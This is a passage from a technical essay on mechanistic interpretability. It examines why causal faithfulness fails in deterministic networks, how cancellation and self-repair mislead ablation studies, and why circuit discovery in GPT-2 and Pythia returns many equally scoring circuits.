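The 2A + 3B model satisfied causal faithfulness only because its units were noisy. Ordinary networks are closer to the deterministic causal model defined in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which computes every hidden variable from a single input variable. Once we know the input, every activation is constant and therefore independent of every other variable. In the network X → H → Y, H and Y are therefore independent given X, although an arrow joins them. The same holds for every edge between two components that the input determines, so causal faithfulness fails on the full computation graph.

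*From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) uses the same kind of chain to show how deterministic variables often break causal faithfulness in practice, even though violations have measure zero among models with true/false variables. The measure-zero argument doesn't rule out violations in ordinary neural networks, because these networks are all deterministic, and deterministic models themselves have measure zero among probabilistic ones.

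An algorithm that relies on independence tests would do badly on such data. Given perfect tests on X → H → Y, PC would find that X and Y are independent given H, and that H and Y are independent given X. It would then delete both edges to Y and return a graph in which the output Y is connected to nothing. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) states that PC is not sound when some relationships are deterministic.

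### Whether any graph is faithful

A distribution that is not faithful to its true graph may still be faithful to another. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post about choosing between circuits, rules this out for neural networks. Because every neuron is a deterministic function of the layer below, it claims, "no faithful DAG exists over network activations". The post gives no proof and cites Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, who make a weaker claim. They write that with deterministic relationships there is "generally" no graph that satisfies both the Markov condition and causal faithfulness. (Without the Markov condition, the question would be trivial, because a graph with no arrows d-separates everything and so every distribution is faithful to it.)

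Their argument uses a list of numbers, its mean and a noisy reading of the mean, but it carries over to networks. Let L be a set of internal activations that together fix the output Y, such as the whole last hidden layer. Then:

- X and Y are independent given L, because L fixes Y.
- L and Y are independent given X, because X fixes both.

If a graph satisfied causal faithfulness, both independences would be d-separations in it. D-separation satisfies the intersection axiom, so together they would imply that X and L are jointly d-separated from Y without conditioning on anything. By the Markov condition, the output would then be independent of the input. Therefore, if a network's output varies with its input, no graph that includes the input, the output and a set of internal activations that determines the output can satisfy both the Markov condition and faithfulness.

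This covers most layered networks, but not every set of activations. If Y is the sum of two independent coin flips, for example, the collider X<sub>1</sub> → Y ← X<sub>2</sub> satisfies both conditions even though Y is deterministic. A small network with a connection that skips a unit is more troubling. Let X be 0, 1 or 2 equally often, with A = max(0, X − 1) and B = X − 2A:

| X | A | B |
|---|---|---|
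| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

The true graph has the arrows X → A, X → B and A → B. The only independence is between A and B given X, so the distribution is not faithful to this graph. It is faithful to the fork A ← X → B, which also satisfies the Markov condition. But the fork omits the real edge A → B, since setting A to 0 when X is 2 changes B from 0 to 2. The post's claim is therefore too strong, but the exception is of little use because the faithful graph is the wrong one.

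### D-separation and factored spaces

*Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) describes several ways of handling deterministic relationships. One early approach removed the deterministic variables before recovering a graph, and later ones added tests to detect them. In a network, removing the deterministic variables would leave only the input.

D-separation, with a capital D, instead changes the rule for reading a graph. *A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence* (2013) describes how to apply it. For each deterministic node outside the conditioning set, we replace its outgoing arrows with arrows from its parents to its children, then check for ordinary separation. In X → H → Y with X known, this replaces H → Y with X → Y. The only path left between H and Y is H ← X → Y, which X blocks, so the rule correctly predicts that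 H and Y are independent given X.

This procedure handles Garrabrant and colleagues' example with the mean in the same way, although they say D-separation does not cover it. They are right that D-separation misses some independences. In the grill example with an exact gauge, the lid temperature and the meat are independent given the gauge reading, but they are not D-separated, because replacing arrows still leaves them with common causes outside the conditioning set. The rule accounts for parents that determine their child's value, but not for a child whose value determines its parent's.

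Garrabrant and colleagues propose dropping the graph and using a factored space model, which describes each possible outcome as a combination of independent factors and each variable as a function of those factors. A variable's history is, roughly, the smallest set of factors that determines it, and two variables are structurally independent when their histories do not overlap. If the factors are two coin flips, the first coin's history contains only its own flip. Given that the coins match, its history contains both flips, because each flip then determines the other. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are independent in every distribution that keeps the factors independent.

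In a network, the factors would be independent parts of the input. Once we know the whole input, every history is empty, so the theory accounts for the independence of the activations. But a history only identifies the parts of the input an activation depends on, not the component that computed it. For example, take the 2·3 − 6 model with discrete noise, since the theory covers only finitely many outcomes. Because X<sub>3</sub> = 3·N<sub>2</sub> + N<sub>3</sub>, its history does not include N<sub>1</sub>, so X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>3</sub> are structurally independent even though an arrow joins them.

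Circuit researchers can address the problem of determinism more directly, because they can set an activation to a value that the input would not produce. In the network with A and B, one such intervention reveals an edge that no amount of data from normal runs could show.

### From no effect to no contribution

Interventions can still mislead when effects cancel. Suppose the 2·3 − 6 model is a network whose input has three independent parts, N<sub>1</sub>, N<sub>2</sub> and N<sub>3</sub>. Unit X<sub>1</sub> copies N<sub>1</sub>, unit X<sub>2</sub> computes 2·X<sub>1</sub> + N<sub>2</sub>, and the output is X<sub>3</sub> = 3·X<sub>2</sub> − 6·X<sub>1</sub> + N<sub>3</sub>. The table shows the results of ablating the edges out of X<sub>1</sub> by replacing the value they carry with zero, which is also its mean.

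| Ablated edges | Output | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3·N<sub>2</sub> + N<sub>3</sub> | 0 |
| X<sub>1</sub> → X<sub>2</sub> | 3·N<sub>2</sub> + N<sub>3</sub> − 6·X<sub>1</sub> | 36 |
| X<sub>1</sub> → X<sub>3</sub> | 3·N<sub>2</sub> + N<sub>3</sub> + 6·X<sub>1</sub> | 36 |
| Both | 3·N<sub>2</sub> + N<sub>3</sub> | 0 |

Ablating either edge alone changes the output a lot relative to its variance of 10, but ablating both leaves it unchanged, so a circuit without them has perfect circuit faithfulness. Unlike the circuits in the earlier cases, where errors cancelled across prompts, this one matches the network on every input, so per-prompt scores and KL divergence would not reveal the omission. The violation of causal faithfulness that caused PC's error, an arrow between two independent variables, thus also allows a circuit to omit two active edges without losing any circuit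 faithfulness.

The result depends on what researchers ablate. Ablating X<sub>1</sub> as a node changes what both X<sub>2</sub> and X<sub>3</sub> receive but leaves the output unchanged, so a search that ablates nodes one at a time would discard X<sub>1</sub>. A search that ablates edges one at a time would keep both edges. Resampling also leaves the output unchanged if both edges carry the value from the same other input, but if they carry values from different inputs, the two effects no longer match and the output changes.

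The smaller circuit is a correct explanation if the purpose is to identify which parts of the input matter, because the output does not depend on N<sub>1</sub>. But it does not correctly explain how the network computes the output, because changing X<sub>1</sub> while holding X<sub>2</sub> fixed changes the network's output but not the circuit's.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects such mistakes to the counterfactual theory of causation, on which most interpretability methods rely. In the theory's simplest form, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. One of the paper's examples has the same structure as the 2·3 − 6 model. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

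The other main problem Mueller raises is redundancy. If Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and both rocks hit it at once, either rock alone would have broken it. This is overdetermination, and a test that removes one cause at a time would find no cause. If Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw preempts Billy's, but the bottle would still break without her throw because Billy's rock would hit it.

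Effects in networks are matters of degree, so a redundant component may still have a small effect. Mueller points out that researchers usually discard components whose effects fall below a threshold, and so treat a small effect as none. He also acknowledges that causes in a network often add up, so that each has a measurable effect. As of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, though researchers had found preemption.

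### Cancellation and backup

Cancellation and backup can both make an ablation look harmless, but they work differently. In cancellation, effects oppose each other while the network runs normally. In backup, one component replaces another that has stopped working. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give a simple model of a backup:

output = q + (1 − q)·b.

Here q is 1 when the primary component is present and 0 after its ablation, and b is the activation of the backup, normally 1 and 0 after ablation. The output stays at 1 unless both are gone. Ablation therefore produces opposite patterns in the two cases:

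| What researchers ablate | Two cancelling edges | Primary and backup |
|---|---|---|
| The first only | Output changes | No change |
| The second only | Output changes | No change |
| Both | No change | Output changes |

While the primary is present, ablating the backup has no effect on the output, and the output's derivative with respect to the backup is zero. The same is true of an irrelevant unit that is also active but feeds nothing. Gong and colleagues use this example to prove that no score based only on such measurements of individual units in the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant unit.

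Evidence of compensation in trained models predates this proof. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers in 2022, and in 2023 McGrath and colleagues reported that layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B compensated for the ablation of other layers. They called this the hydra effect. Researchers now call both kinds of compensation "self-repair".

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues designed a search for components that become important only after others fail. A researcher supplies a primary set of heads, S. For every other head u, the method measures the effect of ablating u with S present and again with S removed:

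score(u) = E(effect of u with S removed) − E(effect of u with S present).

E measures the size of the change in the logits. It is the variance of the change across all possible next tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities in the intact model and averaged over prompts. A head scores zero if it never matters or if it matters equally in both conditions. For each prompt, the method needs only two runs per candidate head, plus two shared runs.

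The main test used the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, with three name movers as S. Removing them lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had documented were already somewhat active before the ablation, with a combined direct contribution of 0.57, which rose to 1.68 afterward. Gong and colleagues then checked how well different scores ranked these eight heads above the other 133 candidates. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

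| Ranking method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Conditional co-ablation with other heads as S | 0.40 |

The last row uses the 16 of 5,000 random three-head sets that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal disturbed the output. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much their removal disturbs the output.

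The AUC is high partly because the two procedures are similar. Wang and colleagues had also identified the backups by removing the name movers and seeing which heads responded. In a separate test, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again but held the method's eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, which stopped them from responding. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, so the top-ranked heads do account for much of the repair.

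The researchers also added the eight heads to a circuit that lacked the backups. The gap between how the circuit and the full model responded to losing the name movers shrank from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding the heads with the largest effects after removal (the second row of the table) instead reduced the gap to 0.18. Those heads included fewer of the documented backups, so a small gap does not show that a researcher has found the right components.

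Results outside this circuit were positive but weaker. Across 12 tests covering four kinds of attention head, the scores correlated positively with directly measured repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other language models, the heads that the method selected completed circuits better than random heads did, but they did better than the next-ranked heads of the same type in only five of the models.

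### Opposition and replacement in trained models

Some apparent backup may really be cancellation. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the two separately by ablating heads that retrieve the correct name in IOI prompts. Other heads, called copy-suppression heads, normally lower the logit of the name that the model is about to predict. When the retrieval heads fail, there is less to suppress, which offsets some of the damage. The researchers divided the result as follows:

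fall in logit difference = lost contribution − reduced suppression − backup response − normalisation.

The last term comes from the network's final rescaling of its activations. When Gupta and colleagues ablated ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Reduced suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, the backup response for 0.51, and normalisation for the remainder. The backup response is the net change in all the remaining heads and MLP layers, so it may include some opposing effects.

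The balance changed with size in the Pythia family. After an ablation removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution, the 410-million-parameter model restored about 0.55 logits, while the 12-billion-parameter model restored only about 0.12. Much of the difference came from suppression, which amounted to about 25% of the normal logit difference in the smaller model and 5% in the larger one. On this task, concluding that a component contributes nothing because ablating it has no effect would be a much worse mistake in the smaller model.

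Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general comes from responses already built into the intact model. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. Instead of deleting an important neuron's signal, they varied its strength, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the value for the opposite answer). They then fitted a straight line to the contribution of each downstream unit:

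contribution = own + γ·λ.

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 units and negative for 52 of those. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 units counterweights because their contribution to the correct answer rises as the original signal weakens. The contribution of one neuron in Gemma, a Google model, went from −2.1, against the correct answer, to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all with negative slopes.

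These results show a graded response instead of a sudden switch, but a negative slope alone does not distinguish opposition from backup. In the formula from Gong and colleagues, the backup contributes 1 − q, which is also a straight line with a negative slope, yet it contributes nothing while the primary works normally. The two differ in their contribution in the intact model, which is negative for an opposing component and zero for a dormant backup. The Gemma neuron clearly meets the test for opposition. Most of the evidence also comes from a single task, with the answer read from one token.

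Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found both patterns among the IOI backup heads. They measured how much the logit difference fell when they replaced a head's activation with its value on a corrupted prompt, first with the name movers working and then with them ablated. For one backup head, the fall grew from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected of a replacement. For another, it went from −0.36 to 0.24, so the head hurt performance when the name movers were working and helped when they were ablated. Three more had about the same effect in both conditions, so they were not replacing the name movers.

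An ablation can also understate what a primary component does. Restoring the normal activation of one name mover head in a run on a corrupted prompt raised the logit difference by 2.575, but replacing that activation in a normal run lowered it by only 0.294. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the difference to interactions with the rest of the network. Among the 144 heads, this one ranks first by the effect of restoring its activation but 12th by the effect of replacing it.

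## Different circuits with equally good scores

A circuit score can identify a circuit only if no other circuit scores as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example of a tie in a network with two internal units. The input X is 0 or 1, units A and B both copy it, and the output is Y = A OR B. The output always equals X, and it still would with either unit alone. This is overdetermination, as when two rocks hit a bottle at once and either would have broken it.

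There are four possible circuits over the internal units. With zero ablation they behave as follows:

| Circuit | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 0 | 1 |
| {A} | 0 | 1 |
| {B} | 0 | 1 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 |

The first three circuits match the network on every input, so accuracy, logit difference and KL divergence all give them perfect scores. In the 2A + 3B network, a graded metric could at least tell the small circuits from the full one. Here, no metric can separate them as long as the ablation value is zero. (Setting one unit to 1 while X is 0 would separate them.)

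A preference for small circuits rules out {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that ignores their labels must rank the two circuits equally. A researcher could break the tie alphabetically, but that choice would give no information about the network.

Many discovery methods return only one of the equally good circuits because they test components one at a time. Suppose such a method starts with {A, B} and tests A first. Removing A changes nothing, so the method discards it. Removing B now makes the output 0 on every input, so the method keeps B and returns {B}. If it had tested B first, it would have returned {A}.

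ACDC, a widely used discovery method, prunes in this way. It works backward from the output and removes each edge whose ablation changes the output by less than a threshold. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC repeatedly on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, changing only the order in which it visited the attention heads within each layer. The order is arbitrary because the heads in a layer run in parallel. With replacement activations from corrupted prompts, the circuits had 353 edges on average. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them. With zero ablation, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, and 302 of the 6,951 edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all of them.

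In causal discovery, PC leaves a line undirected when the data don't determine the arrow's direction, so its output represents a whole Markov equivalence class. ACDC, by contrast, returns one circuit without showing which edges had substitutes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole class of equally good circuits. For the OR network, that would mean reporting that either pathway is enough.

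### Exhaustive search in small networks

The OR network was built to produce a tie, but ties also occur in trained networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to test every circuit. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when its two binary inputs differ. They ran each subgraph with the rest of the network removed and found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy.

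They then tried to work out what each circuit computes by labelling every neuron in it as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron receives two binary signals, and its activation is 0.1 when both are 0, 0.5 when exactly one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if 0.5 counts as "on" and AND if it counts as "off". Either label is acceptable if the neurons that follow can also be labelled consistently. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

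Méloux and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could carry out the intermediate steps. They tested each match with interchange interventions, which replace neurons' activations with those from another input, and checked whether the output changed as it should under the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

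Increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. These are underestimates, because the search at this stage covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components. Every network with a valid interpretation had more than one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to about four gates.

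Exhaustive search is impossible in large networks, but one example suggests that the problem extends beyond tiny ones. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, then searched only its last few layers, which had three neurons each. They found 3,209 valid circuits in those layers. Adding all the earlier layers to any of these gives a valid circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least that many.

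These counts overstate how many separate mechanisms the networks contain. The 85 circuits include the full network, which contains all the others, and adding a harmless edge to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. A circuit also needed only perfect accuracy to count, which is a more lenient criterion than matching the network's numerical output. But nesting doesn't explain all of the circuits, because *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that many incompatible ones remained even after selecting for minimality.

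### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues searched pretrained language models for different circuits with equally good scores. Their method gives every edge an adjustable on/off switch and uses gradient descent to choose the settings, favoring circuits that do the task, use few edges and meet a completeness objective. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges. They call the circuits they found "sheaves", meaning circuits that work with everything else set to zero.

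For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, they found these two:

| | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the complement | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 edges out of 2,351 in total, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other benchmarks, covering several kinds of grammatical agreement and the documentation of Python functions, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11% and had accuracies between 91% and 100%.

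Chen and colleagues also ran the search 20 times on IOI with the overlap penalty. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 distinct edges, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. The researchers conclude that a model has many valid mechanisms for the same task. They distinguish these mechanisms from backup components, arguing that the circuits are all active when the model runs normally.

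If that is right, GPT-2 would be an example of simultaneous overdetermination, which nobody had demonstrated in a large language model as of 2024. But the evidence for this claim is weaker than the evidence that different circuits can score equally well.

Part of the difference between the circuits comes from the penalty. Without it, two runs from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%. Two random sets of edges the size of Circuits 1 and 2 would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%. Runs without the penalty therefore overlap far more than random sets would, and even the penalised pair shares about twice as many edges as expected by chance.

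The circuits also differ mostly in their connections. The nodes of Circuits 1 and 2 overlap by 64%, but this doesn't show much agreement, because the circuits contain 68% and 73% of all the nodes, and random sets of those sizes would overlap by about 54%.

### Accuracy is an easy test to pass

In these experiments, a circuit answers an IOI prompt correctly if it makes the right name more probable than the other. Like the small circuits in the 2A + 3B network, it can be correct without matching the model's output.

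Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep, with two objectives. One rewarded circuits for giving the right answer, and the other for a low KL divergence from the full model's output.

| Task | Objective | Smallest overlap between two circuits | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Right answer | 6% | 98.7% |
| IOI | Match the model | 34% | 97.0% |
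| Python documentation | Right answer | 11% | 99.8% |
| Python documentation | Match the model | 34% | 88.3% |

Circuits that had to match the model's output resembled each other much more. Chen and colleagues suggest that the KL objective keeps edges that help with the rest of the output instead of the task. They may be right, but matching the model's output is also closer to what circuit faithfulness is supposed to measure. These circuits still shared only a third of their combined edges, so the stricter objective reduces non-uniqueness but doesn't remove it.

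The overlap also falls when researchers change details of the prompts that should not matter. Chen and colleagues applied edge attribution patching to IOI prompts that differed only in the names they used, and the resulting circuits became less alike as the method kept more edges. But these circuits performed poorly on the task, so the result is better evidence that the method is unstable than that different circuits can be equally good.

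### What happens in the complement

The complement scores are hard to reconcile with two independent mechanisms. In the OR network, the complement of {A} is {B}, which works perfectly. In GPT-2, the complement of Circuit 1 contains 1,193 of the 1,289 edges in Circuit 2, along with about 30,000 others, but its accuracy in choosing the right name is only 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing. The complement of Circuit 2 contains 1,062 of the 1,158 edges in Circuit 1 and reaches only 45.8%.

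One possible reason is that the 96 shared edges are essential, in which case the circuits would be two versions of a mechanism with a common part. Another is that Circuit 2 works only when the other edges are set to zero, because their normal signals interfere with it. In that case, Circuit 2 could do the task in isolation but wouldn't be doing it inside the full model. Both explanations could be partly right, and running Circuit 2 without the shared edges would help distinguish them.

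The search may also have lowered the complement scores, so they may not reflect the model alone. Its completeness objective concerns what remains after removing the circuit. If that objective rewards circuits whose complements fail, the optimiser could have added edges to Circuit 1 because removing them also disables alternatives such as Circuit 2.

The 20 further circuits support the first explanation. The 11 edges common to all of them form a circuit that scores over 90% on the researchers' own metric. So each circuit contains the same small, high-scoring circuit, even though they look almost completely different when measured by overlap. Overlap counts every edge equally, a weakness Hanna and colleagues also found when they compared circuits with published ones.

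### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues then searched for the smallest working part of the 11 edges. They found a chain of three:

input → first MLP layer → attention head 10.7 → output

Here 10.7 means head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero. The chain has 86.7% accuracy with every other edge set to zero. The researchers removed its edges from the full model to see whether they were indispensable:

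| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

No single edge is necessary, but the three matter a lot as a group. If Circuits 1 and 2 share at least two of these edges, the absence of those edges from both complements could be enough to explain why the complements fail. The edges must also do more than act as a chain, because cutting one link would stop a chain completely and a second cut would make no difference.

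When the researchers banned all three edges from the search, they could not find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on IOI as a whole. They succeeded when they treated prompts with the two name orders, ABBA and BABA, as separate tasks. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against any indispensable core. It is equally natural to read the result as showing that the three edges help a single circuit handle both orders. On that reading, whether the core is indispensable depends on how broadly the researcher defines the task.

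### Finding a computation or building one

Learning which edges to keep resembles training. The weights stay fixed, but the optimiser searches an enormous number of subgraphs for ones that give the right answers. The subgraph it finds could perform a computation that the full model uses or a new one assembled from the model's parts.

A small network shows how pruning could do the second. Let units A, B and D all copy the input X, let unit H compute B − D, and let the output be Y = A + H. In normal operation, B and D cancel, so H is always zero and the output comes entirely from A. But the circuit {B, H} still reproduces the output exactly when A and D are set to zero. Removing D makes H equal X, a signal H never carries in the intact network, and this replaces the missing A.

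This example also reproduces the puzzle of the complement. The complement of {A} is {B, D, H}, which contains the other perfect circuit, {B, H}, but its output is always zero because D cancels B. The example matches GPT-2 only partially, since here the complement of {B, H} still works.

The three-edge circuit in GPT-2 may be a real case of this. Wang and colleagues classed head 10.7 as a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the correct name in the intact model. In the three-edge circuit, the head receives a signal only through its value input, which determines what it copies. Its query and key inputs, which determine where it attends, receive nothing from the prompt, so it attends equally to all the words so far. If it still lowers the logits of the words it attends to, it lowers the logit of the repeated name more than that of the correct name, which occurs only once, and the correct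 name ends up with the higher logit.

On this account, the circuit answers correctly by counting names, using a head that opposes the correct answer in the intact model. This is an inference from the circuit's connections and needs testing, for example on prompts where both names occur equally often. But it shows how 86.7% accuracy could come from a computation that the model doesn't use for the task.

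*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive searches that found many incompatible explanations even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Finding a working subgraph is therefore weak evidence of a learned mechanism. Researchers could run the same optimiser on a randomised GPT-2 and see how much worse the resulting circuits are than those from the trained model.

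However, removing either Circuit 1 or Circuit 2 reduces the model's accuracy from 100% to below 50%, so both contain edges that matter when most of the model is intact. By contrast, the network works perfectly without a circuit such as {B, H}. The GPT-2 circuits probably contain some parts that the model relies on and others that help only under zero ablation, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish between them.

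### A proof that many circuits exist

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for non-uniqueness. They approximate a circuit's effect on the output as the sum of fixed contributions from its edges, and divide the possible effects into small ranges. If there are more circuits than ranges, at least two must fall into the same range and have nearly the same effect. A further counting step shows that, if there are enough circuits, two in the same range will share few edges.

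This shows that the two circuits agree with each other, but not that either agrees with the full model. In the proof, agreement with the full model depends on the assumption that the outputs of pruned models stay close to those of the original. That assumption already contains much of the conclusion, because circuit faithfulness is the property in question.

The counting step also weakens as the number of prompts grows. The graph in the proof has one edge for each attention head and MLP layer, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and fewer than 2<sup>156</sup> circuits of any given size. The bound on the number of ranges at least doubles with each additional prompt. With 156 or more prompts, the argument no longer guarantees that two circuits fall into the same range. The evidence for non-uniqueness in GPT-2 therefore comes from the experiments.

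### Different edges, one mechanism

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* accepts that discovery methods return different circuits but argues that the differences may not matter. It examines 75 circuits for a copying task in which a sequence of words repeats and the model must continue it. The researchers divided the words into four bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed control group. They ran ACDC on three fresh samples from each group in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

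At first, the circuits seemed to specialise. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands (an average of 38.5% versus 36.6% in the largest model). Circuits for rare words were also larger in all but the smallest model.

The researchers then tested whether edges found in only one of the five groups were specialised for that group. They began with the edges common to all five and added the edges unique to one. If the added edges were specialised, they should have helped mainly on that group's kind of word. But the improvement on other groups was between 81% and 97% as large. The unique edges alone had 0% accuracy.

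Other results also suggest a common mechanism:

- In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five groups performed almost as well as the full circuits.
- In the largest model, at most 27% of edges recurred in all three circuits from the same group. Yet circuits from one sample did about as well on prompts from another.
- Models of this kind often copy by means of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and attend to the word that followed it. In the largest model, all 25 heads with this attention pattern belonged to the part common to every group.
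- The researchers replaced the model's internal state at the final position with its state on a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time.

The methods could also detect real differences. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue in the prompt. In six models where direct ablations showed that these two rules used different components, the same procedure found differences in both the circuits and their functions. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave results consistent with the main ones.

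These findings make it unreasonable to infer separate mechanisms just because two circuits have different edges, but they do not fully establish that there is only one mechanism. In the OR network, {A} and {B} share no internal units, yet each would pass any test of transfer between groups because they work equally well on every input. The replacement test can also succeed for two separate mechanisms if both store the answer in the same form by the layer where the researchers intervene.

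The common part is therefore more informative than the transfer results, but how much it explains depends on how many groups must share an edge for it to count as common. Edges present in all five groups recover 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. The near-perfect result requires including edges that are missing from up to two groups. In the largest model, some circuits must use substitutes for some of the common part.

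The choice of what to ablate also affects how many circuits appear equivalent. Many researchers evaluate a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of each component in it, including edges that the discovery method rejected. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five groups by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. This more lenient test gives the same score to all circuits with the same components, even if their edges differ.

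*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* and Chen and colleagues agree that one run of a discovery method does not recover a unique circuit, but they disagree about whether the alternative circuits are separate mechanisms. Chen and colleagues' 20 circuits share 11 edges. This fits the first paper's single-mechanism view better, although the evidence comes from a different model and task, and from a more lenient test.

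### Whether completeness makes the circuit unique

Hanna and colleagues expected a circuit that is both faithful and complete to be relatively unique. Chen and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since they describe their circuits as faithful, sparse and complete. However, they test completeness only once per circuit, by measuring the accuracy of its complement. Wang and colleagues' stronger criterion covers every subset of the circuit, and a circuit with 1,158 edges has 2<sup>1158</sup> subsets. The GPT-2 results therefore don't show whether the circuits meet that criterion.

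Every circuit in a small network can be checked. The OR network has three faithful circuits, but only {A, B} is complete. Circuit {A} is faithful but incomplete, like C<sub>1</sub> in the earlier model with two identical circuits. These results support Hanna and colleagues' argument.

The ablation value also determines which circuits tie. Suppose A and B again copy X, and an OR gate, an AND gate or an ADDER combines them. The OR gate needs at least one input to be on, the AND gate needs both, and the ADDER outputs their sum. The table lists the circuits that match the network perfectly when ablation sets the missing unit to 0 or to 1.

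| Gate | Missing unit set to 0 | Missing unit set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| OR | {A}, {B} and {A, B} | {A, B} |
| AND | {A, B} | {A}, {B} and {A, B} |
| ADDER | {A, B} | {A, B} |

Zero ablation therefore finds both inputs of an AND gate but may keep only one input of an OR gate. Setting missing units to 1 has the opposite problem. Only the ADDER needs both inputs in both tests.

An accuracy metric can remove even that protection. The 2A + 3B network also adds its two units, yet either unit alone passed the accuracy test. IOI accuracy is similar, because components add to the logit difference and the answer is correct whenever the total is positive. If several groups of components are each enough to make the total positive, each group can have perfect accuracy without being complete. This may explain some of the ties in GPT-2.

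Completeness alone does not settle which circuit to report, because the whole network is always complete. Researchers also need minimality, and its versions can disagree. In increasing order of strictness, they require that:

1. every unit matters in at least one situation, as in Wang and colleagues' criterion;
2. no single unit is spare, meaning that removing it always changes the result;
3. no group of units is spare;
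4. no faithful circuit is smaller.

The next table applies these to the OR network, the network with H, and a variant without H in which B and D feed the output directly, so Y = A + B − D. Every circuit in the table is perfectly faithful under zero ablation.

| Network | Circuit | Complete | Strictest version of minimality met |
|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | {A} or {B} | No | 4 |
| A OR B | {A, B} | Yes | 1 |
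| A + H, with H = B − D | {A} | Yes | 4 |
| A + H, with H = B − D | {B, H} | No | 3 |
| A + H, with H = B − D | {A, B, D, H} | Yes | 1 |
| A + B − D | {A} or {B} | Yes | 4 |
| A + B − D | {A, B, D} | Yes | 2 |

In the OR network, completeness and the weakest version of minimality select {A, B}. Under any stricter version, no circuit is acceptable, because each unit is unnecessary when the other is present. In the network with H, both {A} and the whole network satisfy the weakest version, so a stricter one is needed to select {A}. Therefore, no single combination of criteria selects exactly one circuit in both networks.

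In the third network, the circuits {A} and {B} tie even under the strictest combination of criteria. They have no units in common, yet they are equally faithful, complete and minimal. Circuit {A} is complete because the other two units, B and D, cancel each other, so removing A has the same effect on the circuit and on the network. Circuit {B} is complete for the same reason, since A and D also cancel. When H was present, the wiring showed that B was the unit D cancelled, but without H nothing distinguishes A from B.

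## How a good score becomes a claim of identification

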